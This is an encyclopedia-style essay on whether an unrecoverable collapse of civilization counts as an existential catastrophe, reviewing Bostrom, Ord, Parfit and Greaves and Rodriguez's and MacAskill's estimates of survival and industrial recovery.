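# Unrecoverable collapse of civilization as an existential catastrophe

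## When a collapse counts as an existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential. Human extinction is the clearest example. A collapse of civilization, meaning the worldwide failure of government and of the industrial systems that supply food, water, power and transport, is harder to classify because people may survive it. If their descendants rebuild, the collapse was a global catastrophe. It did serious damage worldwide, perhaps the worst in history, but did not permanently destroy humanity's potential. If they never rebuild, the collapse was unrecoverable and, under the main definitions, an existential catastrophe like extinction.

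The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk in *Existential Risks* (2002) as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He reached this definition by sorting risks according to how many people they affect and whether those people can recover. Many disasters that affect everyone are still what he calls endurable, such as a world war fought with conventional weapons, a Nazi-style Reich that lasts a decade, and even a temporary global dark age.

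In *The Precipice*, the usual starting point for arguments about collapse, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2020) uses a shorter definition of existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's "longterm potential". He too holds that new dark ages would not qualify. He divides existential catastrophes into three types by the outcome they make permanent: extinction; unrecoverable collapse, in which humans survive without civilization; and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization survives in a terrible form with little or no value. In an interview with Andy Fitch for the Los Angeles Review of Books, Ord illustrated unrecoverable collapse with a disaster that destroys civilization and also ruins the environment, so that people can never rebuild and remain foragers permanently.

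A collapse must be both global and irreversible to count as an existential catastrophe, according to the entry *Existential catastrophe* on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Most of what people loosely call the end of the world would not qualify. A limited nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, another of Bostrom's examples, might destroy the cities it hit, but humanity's prospects would survive.

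Irreversibility is the harder condition to check, because the survivors of a collapse can't tell whether civilization will eventually recover. Suppose the same nuclear war happens in two worlds and kills the same number of people in each. In one, the survivors' descendants have hospitals and power grids again within a thousand years. In the other, they live at subsistence level until a natural disaster kills them all. Only the second war is an existential catastrophe.

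### Parfit's comparison

The argument that this distinction matters so much owes a great deal to the moral philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Ord calls his mentor, according to The New York Review of Books. In 1984 Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before. Parfit guessed that most people see the bigger gap between peace and the war that kills 99%. He thought the gap between that war and the one that kills everyone was "very much greater".

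Parfit's reason was the length of the future. He wrote that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilization is only a few thousand years old. If that whole possible history were a day, the part so far would last a fraction of a second (about 0.4 seconds, for five thousand years out of a billion). *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) quotes the passage at length. Bostrom calculates that a billion people living sustainably on Earth for a billion years would make at least 10^16 lives of normal length, over a million times the number of people alive now.

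Parfit was right about how most people judge extinction. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert 2019) describes a study by Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber of 2,507 people, drawn from the British and American public and a group of British students. The respondents wanted to prevent extinction, but they did not think it uniquely bad compared with near-extinction catastrophes that allow for recovery.

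The words "allow for recovery" matter a great deal, and Parfit's ranking also depends on the prospect of recovery. Let V be the expected value of the long future under peace, and let r be the share of V that remains after the 99% war. Going from peace to the 99% war destroys billions of lives plus (1 − r)V. Going from there to the 100% war destroys the remaining lives, about 80 million at today's population, plus rV. If V is as large as Parfit and Bostrom believe, the deaths themselves barely affect the comparison. The second step is then larger only if r is above roughly one half, and very much larger only if r is close to 1. At r = 0.9 it is about nine times as large as the first. At r = 0.1 the first step is larger, because the 99% war has already destroyed nine-tenths of V.

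Parfit takes it for granted that r, the probability of recovery, is high. Bostrom has some sympathy with that assumption because he thinks one might expect people to rebuild eventually, even after a complete collapse. Anyone who proposes a permanent collapse therefore needs to explain why recovery would fail. It seems fair to put the burden of argument there, but doing so doesn't establish how high r is.

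### What "recovery" means

Estimates of r are hard to compare because the literature has no standard definition of recovery. Sometimes it means regaining population, which could climb back to several hundred million on pre-industrial farming alone, as it had before 1800. It can also mean regaining industry. The philosopher William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), traces recovery roughly as far as a new industrial revolution. Luisa Rodriguez, who has written some of the most detailed work on the question, sometimes means regaining industry and sometimes regaining present-day technology, which are perhaps a couple of centuries apart.

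Bostrom's standard is far higher than any of these. His 2013 classification includes a category called permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the greatest productive power and control over nature that anyone could feasibly attain. Humanity could stagnate through unrecovered collapse, plateauing (progress levels off for good, perhaps somewhat above where it is now), or an endless cycle of collapse and rebuilding. If people regained everything the world has today but never advanced further, they would have recovered by most ordinary standards but still suffered an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's.

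Recovery can also mean regaining the prospect of a good long-term future, the sense that matters most to Parfit's argument. Neither a large population nor a working steel industry guarantees such a prospect. From here on, "recovery" means a return to roughly today's level of industrial technology, except where an author uses it differently. The prospect of a good future after that return is a separate question.

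### Potential or expected value

"Irreversible" is also hard to apply, because almost nothing is strictly irreversible. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) give the example of a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and leaves humanity only a slight chance of ever escaping. Refusing to call the takeover an existential catastrophe seems wrong, since the reasons for avoiding it are the same as for existential catastrophes. But if humanity does escape, the loss was not permanent. They therefore defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities.

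The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), examines whether existential catastrophe can be defined in terms of "potential" instead. If potential means the value of the best future that is still possible, hardly any event reduces it. Greaves points out that even after extinction, a freak quantum fluctuation could in principle bring everyone back. A dictatorship with a 1% chance of falling also leaves the best future possible, yet it is plainly the kind of event the concept is meant to cover. She also considers measuring potential by how well things would go if humanity followed the best course open to it. This fails too, since many of the feared outcomes, including lasting dictatorships, are catastrophes precisely because people will not follow that course. Greaves concludes that potential, properly understood, is equivalent to expected value.

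Suppose that humanity now has an 80% chance of a good long-term future and that a collapse would cut this to 8%. Suppose also that a good future is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0. On the simplest reading, humanity's potential is the value of the best possible future, which is 1 both before and after the collapse, so potential is intact. Expected value, however, drops from 0.8 to 0.08, a loss of 90%. Greaves suggests that the threshold for losing "a large fraction" of expected value might reasonably be 50% or 90%. The loss here is well above the first threshold and equal to the second. Her measure therefore counts this collapse as an existential catastrophe, or at least a borderline one, even though the survivors still have an 8% chance of a good future.

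If the descendants recover despite the odds, the expected-value definition implies that humanity has recovered from an existential catastrophe, which is a contradiction under the older definitions. Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept this and call such a recovery an "existential eucatastrophe", an event after which expected value is much higher than before. In practice, the two approaches differ less than they seem to. Aird (2020) notes in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* that Ord's book already includes cases where "some remote chance of recovery" remains. Ord deliberately leaves the thresholds vague, whereas Aird would have him write "the vast majority" of humanity's potential.

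Greaves prefers to measure how far expected value would fall if an event were made to happen, rather than how far it falls when someone learns of the event. This keeps bad news from counting as a catastrophe in itself. Her example is a dictatorship that people learn, too late, is permanent. The distinction also applies well to collapse. If survivors discovered a century later that the coal they could have reached with hand tools was gone, their estimate of humanity's prospects would fall sharply, but the discovery would not count as a catastrophe because it destroyed nothing.

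### The objection that the definition smuggles in values

All of this assumes that a world without advanced technology is drastically worse. In *Democratising Risk* (2024), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that this is not obvious. They trace the standard definitions to what they call a techno-utopian approach, which combines three commitments: that moving beyond present human biology is valuable, that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being, and a strong form of longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Bostrom makes his commitments visible by including technological maturity in his account. Ord leaves "potential" undefined, which Cremer and Kemp think is worse because the values are still there but are harder to see.

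Unrecoverable collapse is one of their main examples. They take Ord to mean a permanent return to life without agriculture, and they object that he never explains why farming, cities or states should bring humanity closer to its potential. Someone who prizes virtue, freedom or equality might not find a long future without industry abhorrent. They also object to the order of Ord's plan, in which humanity first makes itself safe and only then holds a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion of what its potential is. They argue that nobody can tell which events threaten that potential without some prior view of what it consists of.

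Ord can reply that he left open how the possible futures determine potential, which he calls "a deliberate choice", because an unrecoverable collapse narrows the options under almost any answer. An industrial society that comes to prefer village life can adopt it, but foragers in a ruined environment have no other way of life open to them. They also cannot deflect an asteroid, so even their simple life is likely to end sooner. Haydn Belfield makes a related defence of longtermism in general in *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* (2021). He grants that Bostrom holds some unusual ethical views but argues that later philosophers have restated the position so that it does not depend on them.

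Cremer and Kemp partly anticipate the argument from lost options. They argue that open options are worth protecting only if some of them are worth having, and that saying which ones is a moral judgement. They are right, but how much this matters depends on the kind of collapse. The argument from lost options is strong if the collapse leaves people foraging permanently in a wrecked environment, since few moral views favour that condition for all later generations. It is much weaker if the result is a stable farming world. Cremer and Kemp note that on Bostrom's original definition, a billion years of sustainable, equitable life without major technological progress is an existential catastrophe, in the same class as extinction by nuclear war in the near future. Anyone who puts these two outcomes in the same class is relying on a substantive theory of what makes the future valuable, and should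 acknowledge that.

### Three steps from collapse to a good future

For those who do think a good long-term future requires advanced technology, the question breaks into three steps. Some people have to survive the collapse and its aftermath. Their descendants have to rebuild industry. The rebuilt civilization then has to get safely past the dangers of advanced technology, quite possibly the same ones that brought down the first. In symbols:

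P(good future | collapse) = P(survival) × P(rebuilding | survival) × P(safe passage | rebuilding)

Rodriguez has estimated the first factor and MacAskill the second, while Ord's figures for the risks of the coming century are relevant to the third. Writers often combine the last two factors, but a comment on the EA Forum post *fruit picking as an existential risk* separates them into the probability of recovery and the probability of flourishing given recovery.

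The 8% in the invented case could come from a low chance of rebuilding or from poor prospects after rebuilding. If survival is certain and a rebuilt civilization would have the same 80% chance as ours of getting through its dangers, then 8% means that the chance of rebuilding industry is one in ten. If survival and rebuilding are both certain, then 8% is the second industrial civilization's chance of getting through its own dangers. Nine-tenths of the expected value is then lost even though the factories and hospitals all come back.

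## Whether the survivors would persist

The first factor in that product is the chance that anyone survives the collapse and its aftermath. Wiblin and Harris (2021), in the 80,000 Hours interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, say that Rodriguez may have spent more time on this question than anyone else. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* (2020), Rodriguez asks whether a collapse would cause human extinction within about a generation. She leaves aside how likely the initial catastrophe is, and whether survivors might stagnate for centuries and die out later.

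She defines collapse strictly, as nearly all the world's critical systems failing at the same time and producing little or nothing for more than six months. She takes three imaginary catastrophes and works through what the survivors would eat, whether they would fight, and what else might kill them. She interviewed experts, read academic papers and popular books, and made rough calculations, some of them based on what she calls "particularly poor sources". She also records the hours she spent on each part, roughly 13 to 23 in total. She presents the study as a first step, which seems accurate.

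### Three catastrophes

In the first case, something like a pandemic kills half the world's population and damages nothing else. Rodriguez doubts that civilization would collapse with four billion people left to run it. If it did, she expects violent competition for food to leave between 10 and 100 million survivors, but she still thinks extinction "exceedingly unlikely". One commenter on her post thought this too pessimistic, because half the population would need only half the food and could keep the better half of the farmland and power plants running. Another was less sure, because workers might stay home for fear of infection and the army probably could not replace them.

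The second case is a nuclear war that kills 90% of people, wrecks infrastructure and causes a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight for years. Of the 800 million survivors, Rodriguez expects somewhere between hundreds of thousands and hundreds of millions to get through the famine and fighting that follow. In the climate models she uses, temperatures fall by 10 to 30°C in the Northern Hemisphere but by only 5 to 10°C in the Southern, so people could probably still farm in Australia and New Zealand. The cold would end within about ten years. Fallout worries her less because, if it scales with explosive yield, today's American and Russian arsenals might leave lethal levels on 7.5% of the Northern Hemisphere's land.

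She rates this case "very unlikely". A commenter says this means 1 to 10% on her scale and thinks that is too high, pointing out that the world had about 800 million people in 1750 and that yields of some major crops have since risen by more than 600%.

In the third case, nuclear and biological weapons kill 99.99% of people and leave 800,000. The survivors might live in bands too small to avoid inbreeding. Rodriguez calculates that if they spread out evenly in bands of ten, each band would have to cross an area about the size of Oxfordshire to meet another. She expects many to manage this within a generation, unless fear of disease or violence keeps them apart. She considers extinction "fairly unlikely". (One sentence in the post says "fairly likely", but her summary and conclusion show that this is a slip.) To account for the extra obstacles, she adds 10–20%, presumably in percentage points,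 to her estimate for the second case.

She guesses that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, even if the catastrophe spares the climate and infrastructure. This is in slight tension with the third case, where she expects natural shocks to shrink the 800,000 survivors to tens of thousands over the following decades, close to that range. The third case leaves a fairly thin margin for survival, but the two judgements can be reconciled, because people still alive after twenty years have learned to feed themselves, while most of 80,000 people in the first week after a catastrophe have not.

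### Why she expects survivors

Survivors could live off shops, grain stores and abandoned fuel while they learned to farm. Rodriguez calls this time the "grace period", a term she takes from Lewis Dartnell's rebuilding manual *The Knowledge*. The more people die, the longer the supplies would last for everyone else. In the post she estimates that they would feed a population in the billions for several months to a year, although in the Wiblin and Harris interview she says supermarket food would last days and grain a week or two. In the third case even the scarcest supplies would last 50 years in theory, so the limit would be how soon they spoiled.

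Many people would not need to learn how to produce food. Rodriguez estimates that there are one to two billion subsistence farmers, and assumes that at least a tenth of them could keep farming without industrial supplies. She also considers contrary evidence from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who describes European explorers starving in places where local people lived well. The more than 100 men of the Franklin expedition slowly died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the Inuit did. Rodriguez searched a best-selling survival handbook for the techniques that would have saved such explorers and found nearly all of them. But finding a seal's breathing hole is much harder than reading about how to do it, so the handbook does little to answer Henrich. Subsistence farmers are a stronger reason to think survivors would persist.

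The damage would also vary from place to place. Nuclear winter might end farming on one continent and only reduce harvests on another, and a drought that kills one group would not reach a group an ocean away. Humanity dies out only if every region fails, because a tiny remnant is enough to repopulate the Earth. Rodriguez puts the minimum viable population, the smallest group with enough genetic diversity to do so, at 100 to 1,000 people. A smaller group could still survive. Today's ten million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. A commenter objected that biologists normally use the term for a population large enough to withstand natural disasters as well as inbreeding. That number would presumably be higher.

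### The calculation for eight million survivors

Rodriguez combines these last two points in a short calculation. Suppose that there are n groups of survivors and that each has probability p of dying out. Suppose also that their fates are independent, meaning that the failure of one group makes no other group more or less likely to fail. Humanity goes extinct only if all n groups die out, so

P(extinction) = p^n

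For the sake of argument, Rodriguez sets p, the probability that any one group dies out, at 0.99, much higher than she thinks reasonable. If eight million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, the probability of extinction is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 it is 45%, and with 8 groups of a million it is 92%. The probability rises with group size only because p stays the same. In reality, a group of a million is far less likely to die out than a group of ten thousand.

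She warns that the calculation understates the risk if the groups' fates are correlated. The simplest correction is to let c be the probability of a shared shock that kills every group. The total is then

P(extinction) = c + (1 − c)p^n

The second term covers the case where no shared shock occurs and the groups all die out separately. This term shrinks as the number of groups grows, but the total never falls below c.

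| Groups (p = 0.99) | No shared shock | c = 1% | c = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 groups of 1,000 | about 10^-35 | 1% | 10% |
| 800 groups of 10,000 | 0.03% | 1.03% | 10.03% |
| 80 groups of 100,000 | 45% | 45% | 50% |
| 8 groups of 1,000,000 | 92% | 92% | 93% |

A 1% chance of a shared shock makes extinction about thirty times as likely for the 800 groups, and adding more groups gives almost no further protection.

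The groups' fates can also be correlated without a common disaster. Nobody knows how hard it would be for city dwellers to take up farming in a cold, ruined country, but the difficulty would be much the same for every group. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the task is manageable and each group's chance of dying out, p, is 0.9, and a 10% chance that it is nearly impossible and p is 0.999. The average p is about 0.91, and 0.91^800 is practically zero. But if the task is nearly impossible, the chance that all 800 groups die out is 0.999^800, or 45%, so the overall risk is about 4.5%. The calculation therefore can't support the minuscule probabilities it sometimes yields, though it still shows how pessimistic someone has to be about every group at once to expect extinction.

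A commenter pointed out that Rodriguez runs the calculation for the first case from the initial four billion survivors, although she expects violence to reduce them to 10–100 million. Her figures give the average survivor a nearly 99% chance of dying in that period, which makes it harder to dismiss a high p as implausible. The commenter doubted that this changes the conclusion much, because the calculation for the third case starts from only 800,000 people and the risk is still fairly low. For that case, Rodriguez's upper limits for p give a risk of about 1 in 5,000 with 80 groups of 10,000 (p = 0.9) and 17% with 8 groups of 100,000 (p = 0.8).

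### Rome, the Black Death and Hiroshima

MacAskill looks to history for evidence of resilience and uses Rome as his example of a real collapse. The city had about a million inhabitants for the first two centuries AD and did not pass that number again until the 1930s, according to the *End Notes* to *What We Owe The Future*. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans and about a tenth of the world's population, yet A Happier World, in a video based on MacAskill's chapter, says it did little to slow technology. Some economic historians think it sped up later growth, since the survivors had more land each and European wages more than doubled over the next century.

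Hiroshima is the most striking case. Rodriguez told Wiblin and Harris that the bomb burned or flattened 90% of its buildings, but that trains were running by about the second day and a bank reopened within days. MacAskill acknowledges in his notes that he chose unusually fast recoveries. Some services came back quickly because they lay outside the blast zone. The bank had lost most of its records and paid out on trust. Large parts of the city remained in ruins for months or years.

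These cases are good evidence that people can keep feeding themselves and cooperating after appalling losses. They are much weaker evidence about a global collapse, because in each case the outside world still functioned. Hiroshima was in a country that still had railways and engineers. Michael Aird (writing as MichaelA, 2020) notes in *Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse* that Rome fell gradually, much of the world was unaffected, and even the affected regions kept many elements of civilization. Rodriguez similarly concedes that although sociologists find people seldom loot or fight after a hurricane or tsunami, those people can expect help to arrive.

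The Americas after European contact may be a closer match for Rodriguez's second case. Colonists brought epidemics that killed about 90% of the indigenous population, according to an estimate in *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of research on what could kill everyone. Indigenous peoples survived, even though the outsiders who arrived were mostly conquering them rather than helping. That supports her view that a 90% loss is a long way from extinction, though the survivors in the Americas did not have to farm through a nuclear winter.

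Archaeology supplies a larger sample. In a survey of ancient collapses, Middleton argues that popular accounts overlook how resilient the communities were. Jehn (2024) discusses data on early societies in which most regional population declines took 100 to 500 years to reverse. Regions with more frequent downturns recovered faster, so a global civilization that has never been through one may recover more slowly. The sample also excludes any collapse that killed everyone, because no one would have been left to record it.

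Humanity survived when perhaps ten million people lived on Earth around 8000 BC, but a modern population reduced to that size would not necessarily survive too, because its circumstances would be different. In some ways the survivors would be better off. In the discussion under MichaelA's post, Gavin Taylor argued that small groups of subsistence farmers would lose much of today's technology but would probably keep more of it than an equally small population with no advanced society before it. They would have steel knives, plastic bottles and potatoes in places where no one used to grow them.

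Unlike most survivors of a modern collapse, ancient foragers had learned since childhood how to live where they were. A commenter on Rodriguez's post warned that modern crop varieties may do worse than traditional ones without artificial fertiliser and pesticides. The commenter also feared that starving survivors, at first far too numerous for wild food to support, would hunt and gather edible species to extinction before their own numbers fell. So we can't assume that survivors would do at least as well as ancient foragers did.

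### Hazards that reach every group

ÓhÉigeartaigh asks whether each hazard could kill everyone. He knows of no credible account in which a natural pandemic is the primary cause of extinction, and he thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause it directly. Climate scientists still disagree about nuclear winter. One team estimates that a war between Russia and the United States could kill over five billion people, while another predicts much less soot. He calls extinction "a very high bar" even for several threats combined.

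Rodriguez claims that no natural disaster has ever come close to wiping out humanity. A commenter objected by asking about the Toba eruption of 74,000 years ago, which some researchers once thought nearly did so. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that more recent evidence makes this unlikely. He also cites an estimate, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, that natural hazards have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of causing extinction in any year. That is at most about 0.1% over a thousand years, though the estimate is for people who already knew how to live off the land.

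ÓhÉigeartaigh is less reassuring about technologies that don't exist yet, which are also the most likely sources of a large c. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work towards mirror bacteria, synthetic organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in existing life. They argued that such bacteria would probably get past the immune systems of humans, animals and plants, and might spread invasively. Distance protects scattered groups from each other's droughts and wars, but it would protect them much less from an organism that spreads through soil and crops.

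One of Rodriguez's commenters thinks the risk of extinction by war comes mostly from future wars fought with arsenals far larger than today's, including millions of nuclear warheads and billions of drones that hunt down survivors, even in bunkers. Rodriguez argues that people who can barely feed themselves probably couldn't use weapons of mass destruction, and that scattered groups make poor targets. Another commenter replied that some groups might get such weapons working again before anyone restores treaties or a balance of power, and that many people would want revenge after billions of deaths. If so, a partial collapse, in which some countries keep their power grids and missiles, could be more dangerous than the total collapse Rodriguez studied.

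## Whether industrial civilization would be rebuilt

Survivors of a collapse would have until they went extinct to rebuild industry. Even a society that took 20,000 years to reinvent the steam engine would have recovered, as long as no asteroid or supervolcano killed everyone first. The chance of recovery therefore depends on how long industry takes to return and how often natural disasters wipe out species like ours.

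Rodriguez analyzes this race in a rough draft written between October 2019 and April 2020, separately from her study of survival. She posted it more than two years later because other researchers were already building on it, and she warned that parts of it were probably substantially wrong. She pessimistically assumes that people have lost farming as well as industry and live by hunting and gathering, so their descendants have to go through both the agricultural and industrial revolutions again.

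### What one industrial revolution can show

Rodriguez is not very worried about whether survivors would return to farming. After the last glacial period ended some 11,700 years ago, people in several parts of the world took up farming independently, within about 5,000 years of each other. The leading explanation is that domesticating plants requires a stable, mild climate. If so, people start farming fairly soon once the climate is suitable, and she expects survivors in such a climate to be farming again within years.

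Industry is harder to judge because it began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. This is weak evidence that it needs rare conditions. Rodriguez points out that trade already linked much of the world by then, and British methods spread so quickly that no other country had time to industrialize independently. There would have been only one industrial revolution even if the conditions for it were common. A single success is also weak evidence that industry would return, since anyone who asks the question must already live in an industrial world, even if industrialization was unlikely.

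Historians have looked for earlier societies that came close to industrializing. Rome around the first century had a growing population, rising coal production, wide trade and property rights. Song China had the blast furnace and water-powered textile machinery, and its harvests grew faster than its population until the boom stalled in the thirteenth century. Some academics think either could have industrialized with better luck. Others think industry also needed the resources of an extractive empire, or institutions and a culture that rewarded invention.

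The Americas are a less encouraging case, which MacAskill discusses in the end notes to *What We Owe The Future*. By 1500, people there had farmed for thousands of years but were not close to industrial technology. Nobody knows whether or when they would have industrialized without European colonization. MacAskill still expects fewer barriers to industrialization after a collapse, because knowledge of industrial processes would very likely survive.

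In *Will MacAskill*, a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, MacAskill said that if the industrial revolution had not happened in Britain, it would have happened somewhere eventually, though perhaps centuries or thousands of years later. If thousands of societies stagnate and one grows, that one eventually makes up the whole economy. This is a good reason to expect industry to spread once it starts, but it doesn't show how long it would take to start.

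### Rodriguez's waiting times

To be conservative, Rodriguez accepts that the British conditions were special and assumes that they are equally likely to arise in any year. She estimates that the average wait between farming and industry would be 10,000 years if about half of all re-runs of history would have industrialized as early as ours did, and 90,000 years if only one in ten would have.

She then adjusts for how a second attempt would differ from the first. A factor of 2 means recovery is twice as fast, and a factor below 1 means it is slower.

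| What differs the second time | Rodriguez's factor |
|---|---|
| Leftover goods, but depleted natural resources | 0.5–1.5 |
| Books and surviving knowledge | 1.1–2 |
| Faster population growth | 1.1–3 |
| Institutions, norms and values | 5–10 |
| Possible aversion to technology | 0.9–1 |
| All of them multiplied together | 2.7–90 |
| The same without institutions | 0.5–9 |

Dividing 10,000 years by the combined factor gives a wait of roughly 100 to 3,700 years, and dividing 90,000 years by it gives 1,000 to 33,000 years.

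Institutions contribute more to Rodriguez's estimate than any other factor, though she calls her view of them "very speculative". Without this factor, a second industrial revolution could take longer than the first, and the pessimistic range becomes 10,000 to 165,000 years. She argues that many norms and political institutions have lasted for centuries or millennia, while tools go out of date. She also asks how much faster people would have got through the Middle Ages if they had understood and applied the scientific method. But survivors could learn the scientific method from books, which she counts as a separate factor, so she may be counting some of the advantage twice. Property rights and honest courts also need a government to enforce them, and governments would have failed in the collapse.

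Her case for books is more concrete. The world has 2.6 million libraries, about 80,000 of them in countries that have extremely dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Books in dry places could last for centuries. She acknowledges that people have lost skills despite having examples in front of them. Islanders in Vanuatu forgot how to build seaworthy canoes, and Europeans mostly lost the knowledge of how to make concrete until 1824, although the Pantheon was still standing. She replies that neither group had a written manual.

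Lewis Dartnell, who supervised her draft, thinks a library would not be much of a manual either. He told 80,000 Hours that library books may explain current methods, which are too advanced for someone starting from nothing. His favourite advice for survivors is germ theory, along with instructions for making glass and a simple microscope so that they could test the theory themselves.

Another problem with dividing the whole wait by a fixed number is that a book that lasts 500 years can't speed up a recovery that takes 33,000. If the survivors' descendants haven't rebuilt within the first thousand years or so, most of the books will have rotted and the old institutions will be known only from legends. After that, progress might be about as slow as it was the first time. So recovery seems likely to be either much faster than Rodriguez's pessimistic range or much slower.

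Several of her commenters expect rebuilding to be fast. One estimates about 200 years, half to reach something like ancient Athens and half to industrialize from there, because people would know that aeroplanes and cannons were possible and would want them. Another suggests that poor countries that caught up with rich ones are a better comparison than the original course of history. But those countries could buy machines and send students abroad, and a global collapse would leave no industrial countries to provide the machines or the training.

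### The race against extinction

Let T be the average wait for industry in years, and m the chance of natural extinction in any one year. If either event can happen at any time, the chance that industry comes first is

P(recovery) = 1 / (1 + mT)

Rodriguez takes m to be 1 in 870,000, an estimate based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, which ÓhÉigeartaigh also cites. Her headline odds of recovery, 97% to 99.99%, fit this formula closely. She also tries a much higher rate, 1 in 14,000. The last column below shows the result at that rate if the wait is a fixed number of years instead of an average.

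| Wait for industry | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 14,000, fixed wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 99.99% | 99% | 99% |
| 3,700 years | 99.6% | 79% | 77% |
| 33,000 years | 96% | 30% | 9% |
| 90,000 years (no speed-up) | 91% | 13% | 0.2% |
| 165,000 years (slowest, without institutions) | 84% | 8% | under 0.01% |

At the lower extinction rate, civilization has a 91% chance of recovering even if recovery takes 90,000 years on average and nothing from the old world helps. Rodriguez's optimism therefore depends mostly on the extinction rate, and the doubts about books and institutions barely weaken it.

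At the higher extinction rate, the length of the wait matters a great deal. For her slowest case, Rodriguez's table gives a 32% chance of recovery before extinction, whereas the chance of surviving a fixed wait of 33,000 years is only about 9%. Her figure matches the formula with an average wait of 30,000 years, so she seems to have rounded the speed-up from 2.7 to 3. Most of the gap comes from treating the wait as an average, because some recoveries then happen in the first few thousand years, when extinction is less likely to have occurred. That makes sense if industry depends on a lucky combination of circumstances that could occur in any century, but less sense if people have to relearn metalworking, then chemistry, then precision engineering, each of which takes time. The true figure at this rate is probably between 9% and 32%.

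The higher rate is an upper bound, however. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall calculated it from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, and they think the true rate is likely below 1 in 87,000. At 1 in 87,000, an average wait of 33,000 years leaves a 72% chance of recovery. The rate of 1 in 870,000 may be too low, because a genus survives as long as any of its species does. Every species of *Homo* except ours has died out, some perhaps because of competition from ours.

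Rodriguez's odds also assume that industry would return if people survived long enough. If there is instead a probability s that something blocks it permanently, the chance of recovery is (1 − s) / (1 + mT). At the lower extinction rate, even a modest s matters more than thousands of years of delay. A 10% chance of a permanent block lowers the chance of recovery about as much as adding 90,000 years to the average wait.

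### A hotter world

By the time she posted the draft, Rodriguez thought permanent stagnation somewhat more likely than she had when writing it, though she gave no new estimate. Her main reason was that people might heat the planet enough to make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers. Temperatures would then take hundreds of thousands of years to return to current levels.

She seems to be right about how long the heat would last. MacAskill's best guess in *What We Owe The Future* is that 10,000 years after emissions stop, the planet would still be about as warm as when they stopped. Falling carbon dioxide and the loss of other greenhouse gases would cool it, but shrinking ice sheets would roughly cancel that cooling.

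Extreme heat is much less likely than she might fear. *Climate Change Longtermism* (2023), a report that accompanies MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, estimates that current policy will most likely lead to about 2.7°C of warming above pre-industrial levels, with around a 5% chance of 4°C and well below a 1% chance of 6°C. MacAskill adds that even 15°C of warming would not push North America, Europe or China past the temperatures that kill the major food crops. But crops can fail at temperatures well below those that kill them, and survivors would lack the irrigation and plant breeding that help modern farmers adapt. Lasting heat is a good reason to raise s, though probably not by much unless the collapse comes after far more warming than is now expected.

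### Coal

Britain industrialized on coal that miners could reach with simple tools. Much of that coal is gone, but surface mines still held about 7,800 exajoules of energy in 2010, according to an estimate MacAskill cites in his end notes. The world used about 7,400 exajoules of fossil energy between 1800 and 1980, so the remaining surface coal could in principle supply as much energy as the world used in that period. A single mine in Wyoming, North Antelope Rochelle, holds about 24 exajoules, more than half of the 44 exajoules of fossil energy that, by his count, the whole world used between 1800 and 1850.

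Survivors who live far from such a mine would get little from it at first. Dartnell told 80,000 Hours that a lot of coal lies close to the surface in places like China and Russia, but he has also considered people with no coal within walking distance. In a 2015 essay for *Aeon*, he imagined a world without usable fossil fuels. MacAskill (2022) recommended the essay on Twitter and noted its unfortunate conclusion that reindustrializing would be difficult.

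Electricity isn't the main obstacle to rebuilding. Survivors could attach generators to windmills and water wheels, and Rodriguez cites a traditional windmill that produced over 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year with a generator attached. That is slightly more than the amount that supports an average European for a year, about 40,000, so restoring present living standards would take a great many windmills. Solar panels would have to come later, because they need silicon almost as pure as a computer chip's, which only an industrial society can produce. Mirrors that focus sunlight to boil water are much easier to make.

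Steel and cement are the main difficulty because making them takes intense heat. Charcoal can supply that heat, and Dartnell says a large share of Brazil's steelmaking already uses it. Survivors could also melt down the metal in ruined buildings, and even badly corroded metal would serve as rich ore a thousand years later. Forests would grow back over abandoned farmland within a decade or two of a collapse, but as the population grew, people would want that land for farming again. Britain met this limit in Elizabethan times, when wood near the towns grew scarce and expensive and people began to turn to coal. Charcoal could therefore be enough to restart industry but not to expand it very far.

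In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill puts the chance of recovery at 95% or more with today's natural resources, and below 90% once people have used up the easily accessible fossil fuels. He gives this as a reason, besides climate change, to leave coal in the ground. If there were a 2% chance of a collapse after the easily accessible coal was gone, lowering the chance of recovery by five percentage points would add a 1 in 1,000 chance of never recovering. MacAskill has proposed buying a coal mine to keep it shut. *Should we buy coal mines?* examines whether this would be feasible in the United States and Australia.

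It is uncertain how soon the easily mined coal might run out. *Climate Change Longtermism* treats burning all the fossil fuels as very unlikely, since low-carbon technology would have to stall and coal mining improve a great deal. But surface coal could run out long before the rest because it is the cheapest to mine. MacAskill notes that steel and cement makers may still need coal after power stations stop burning it.

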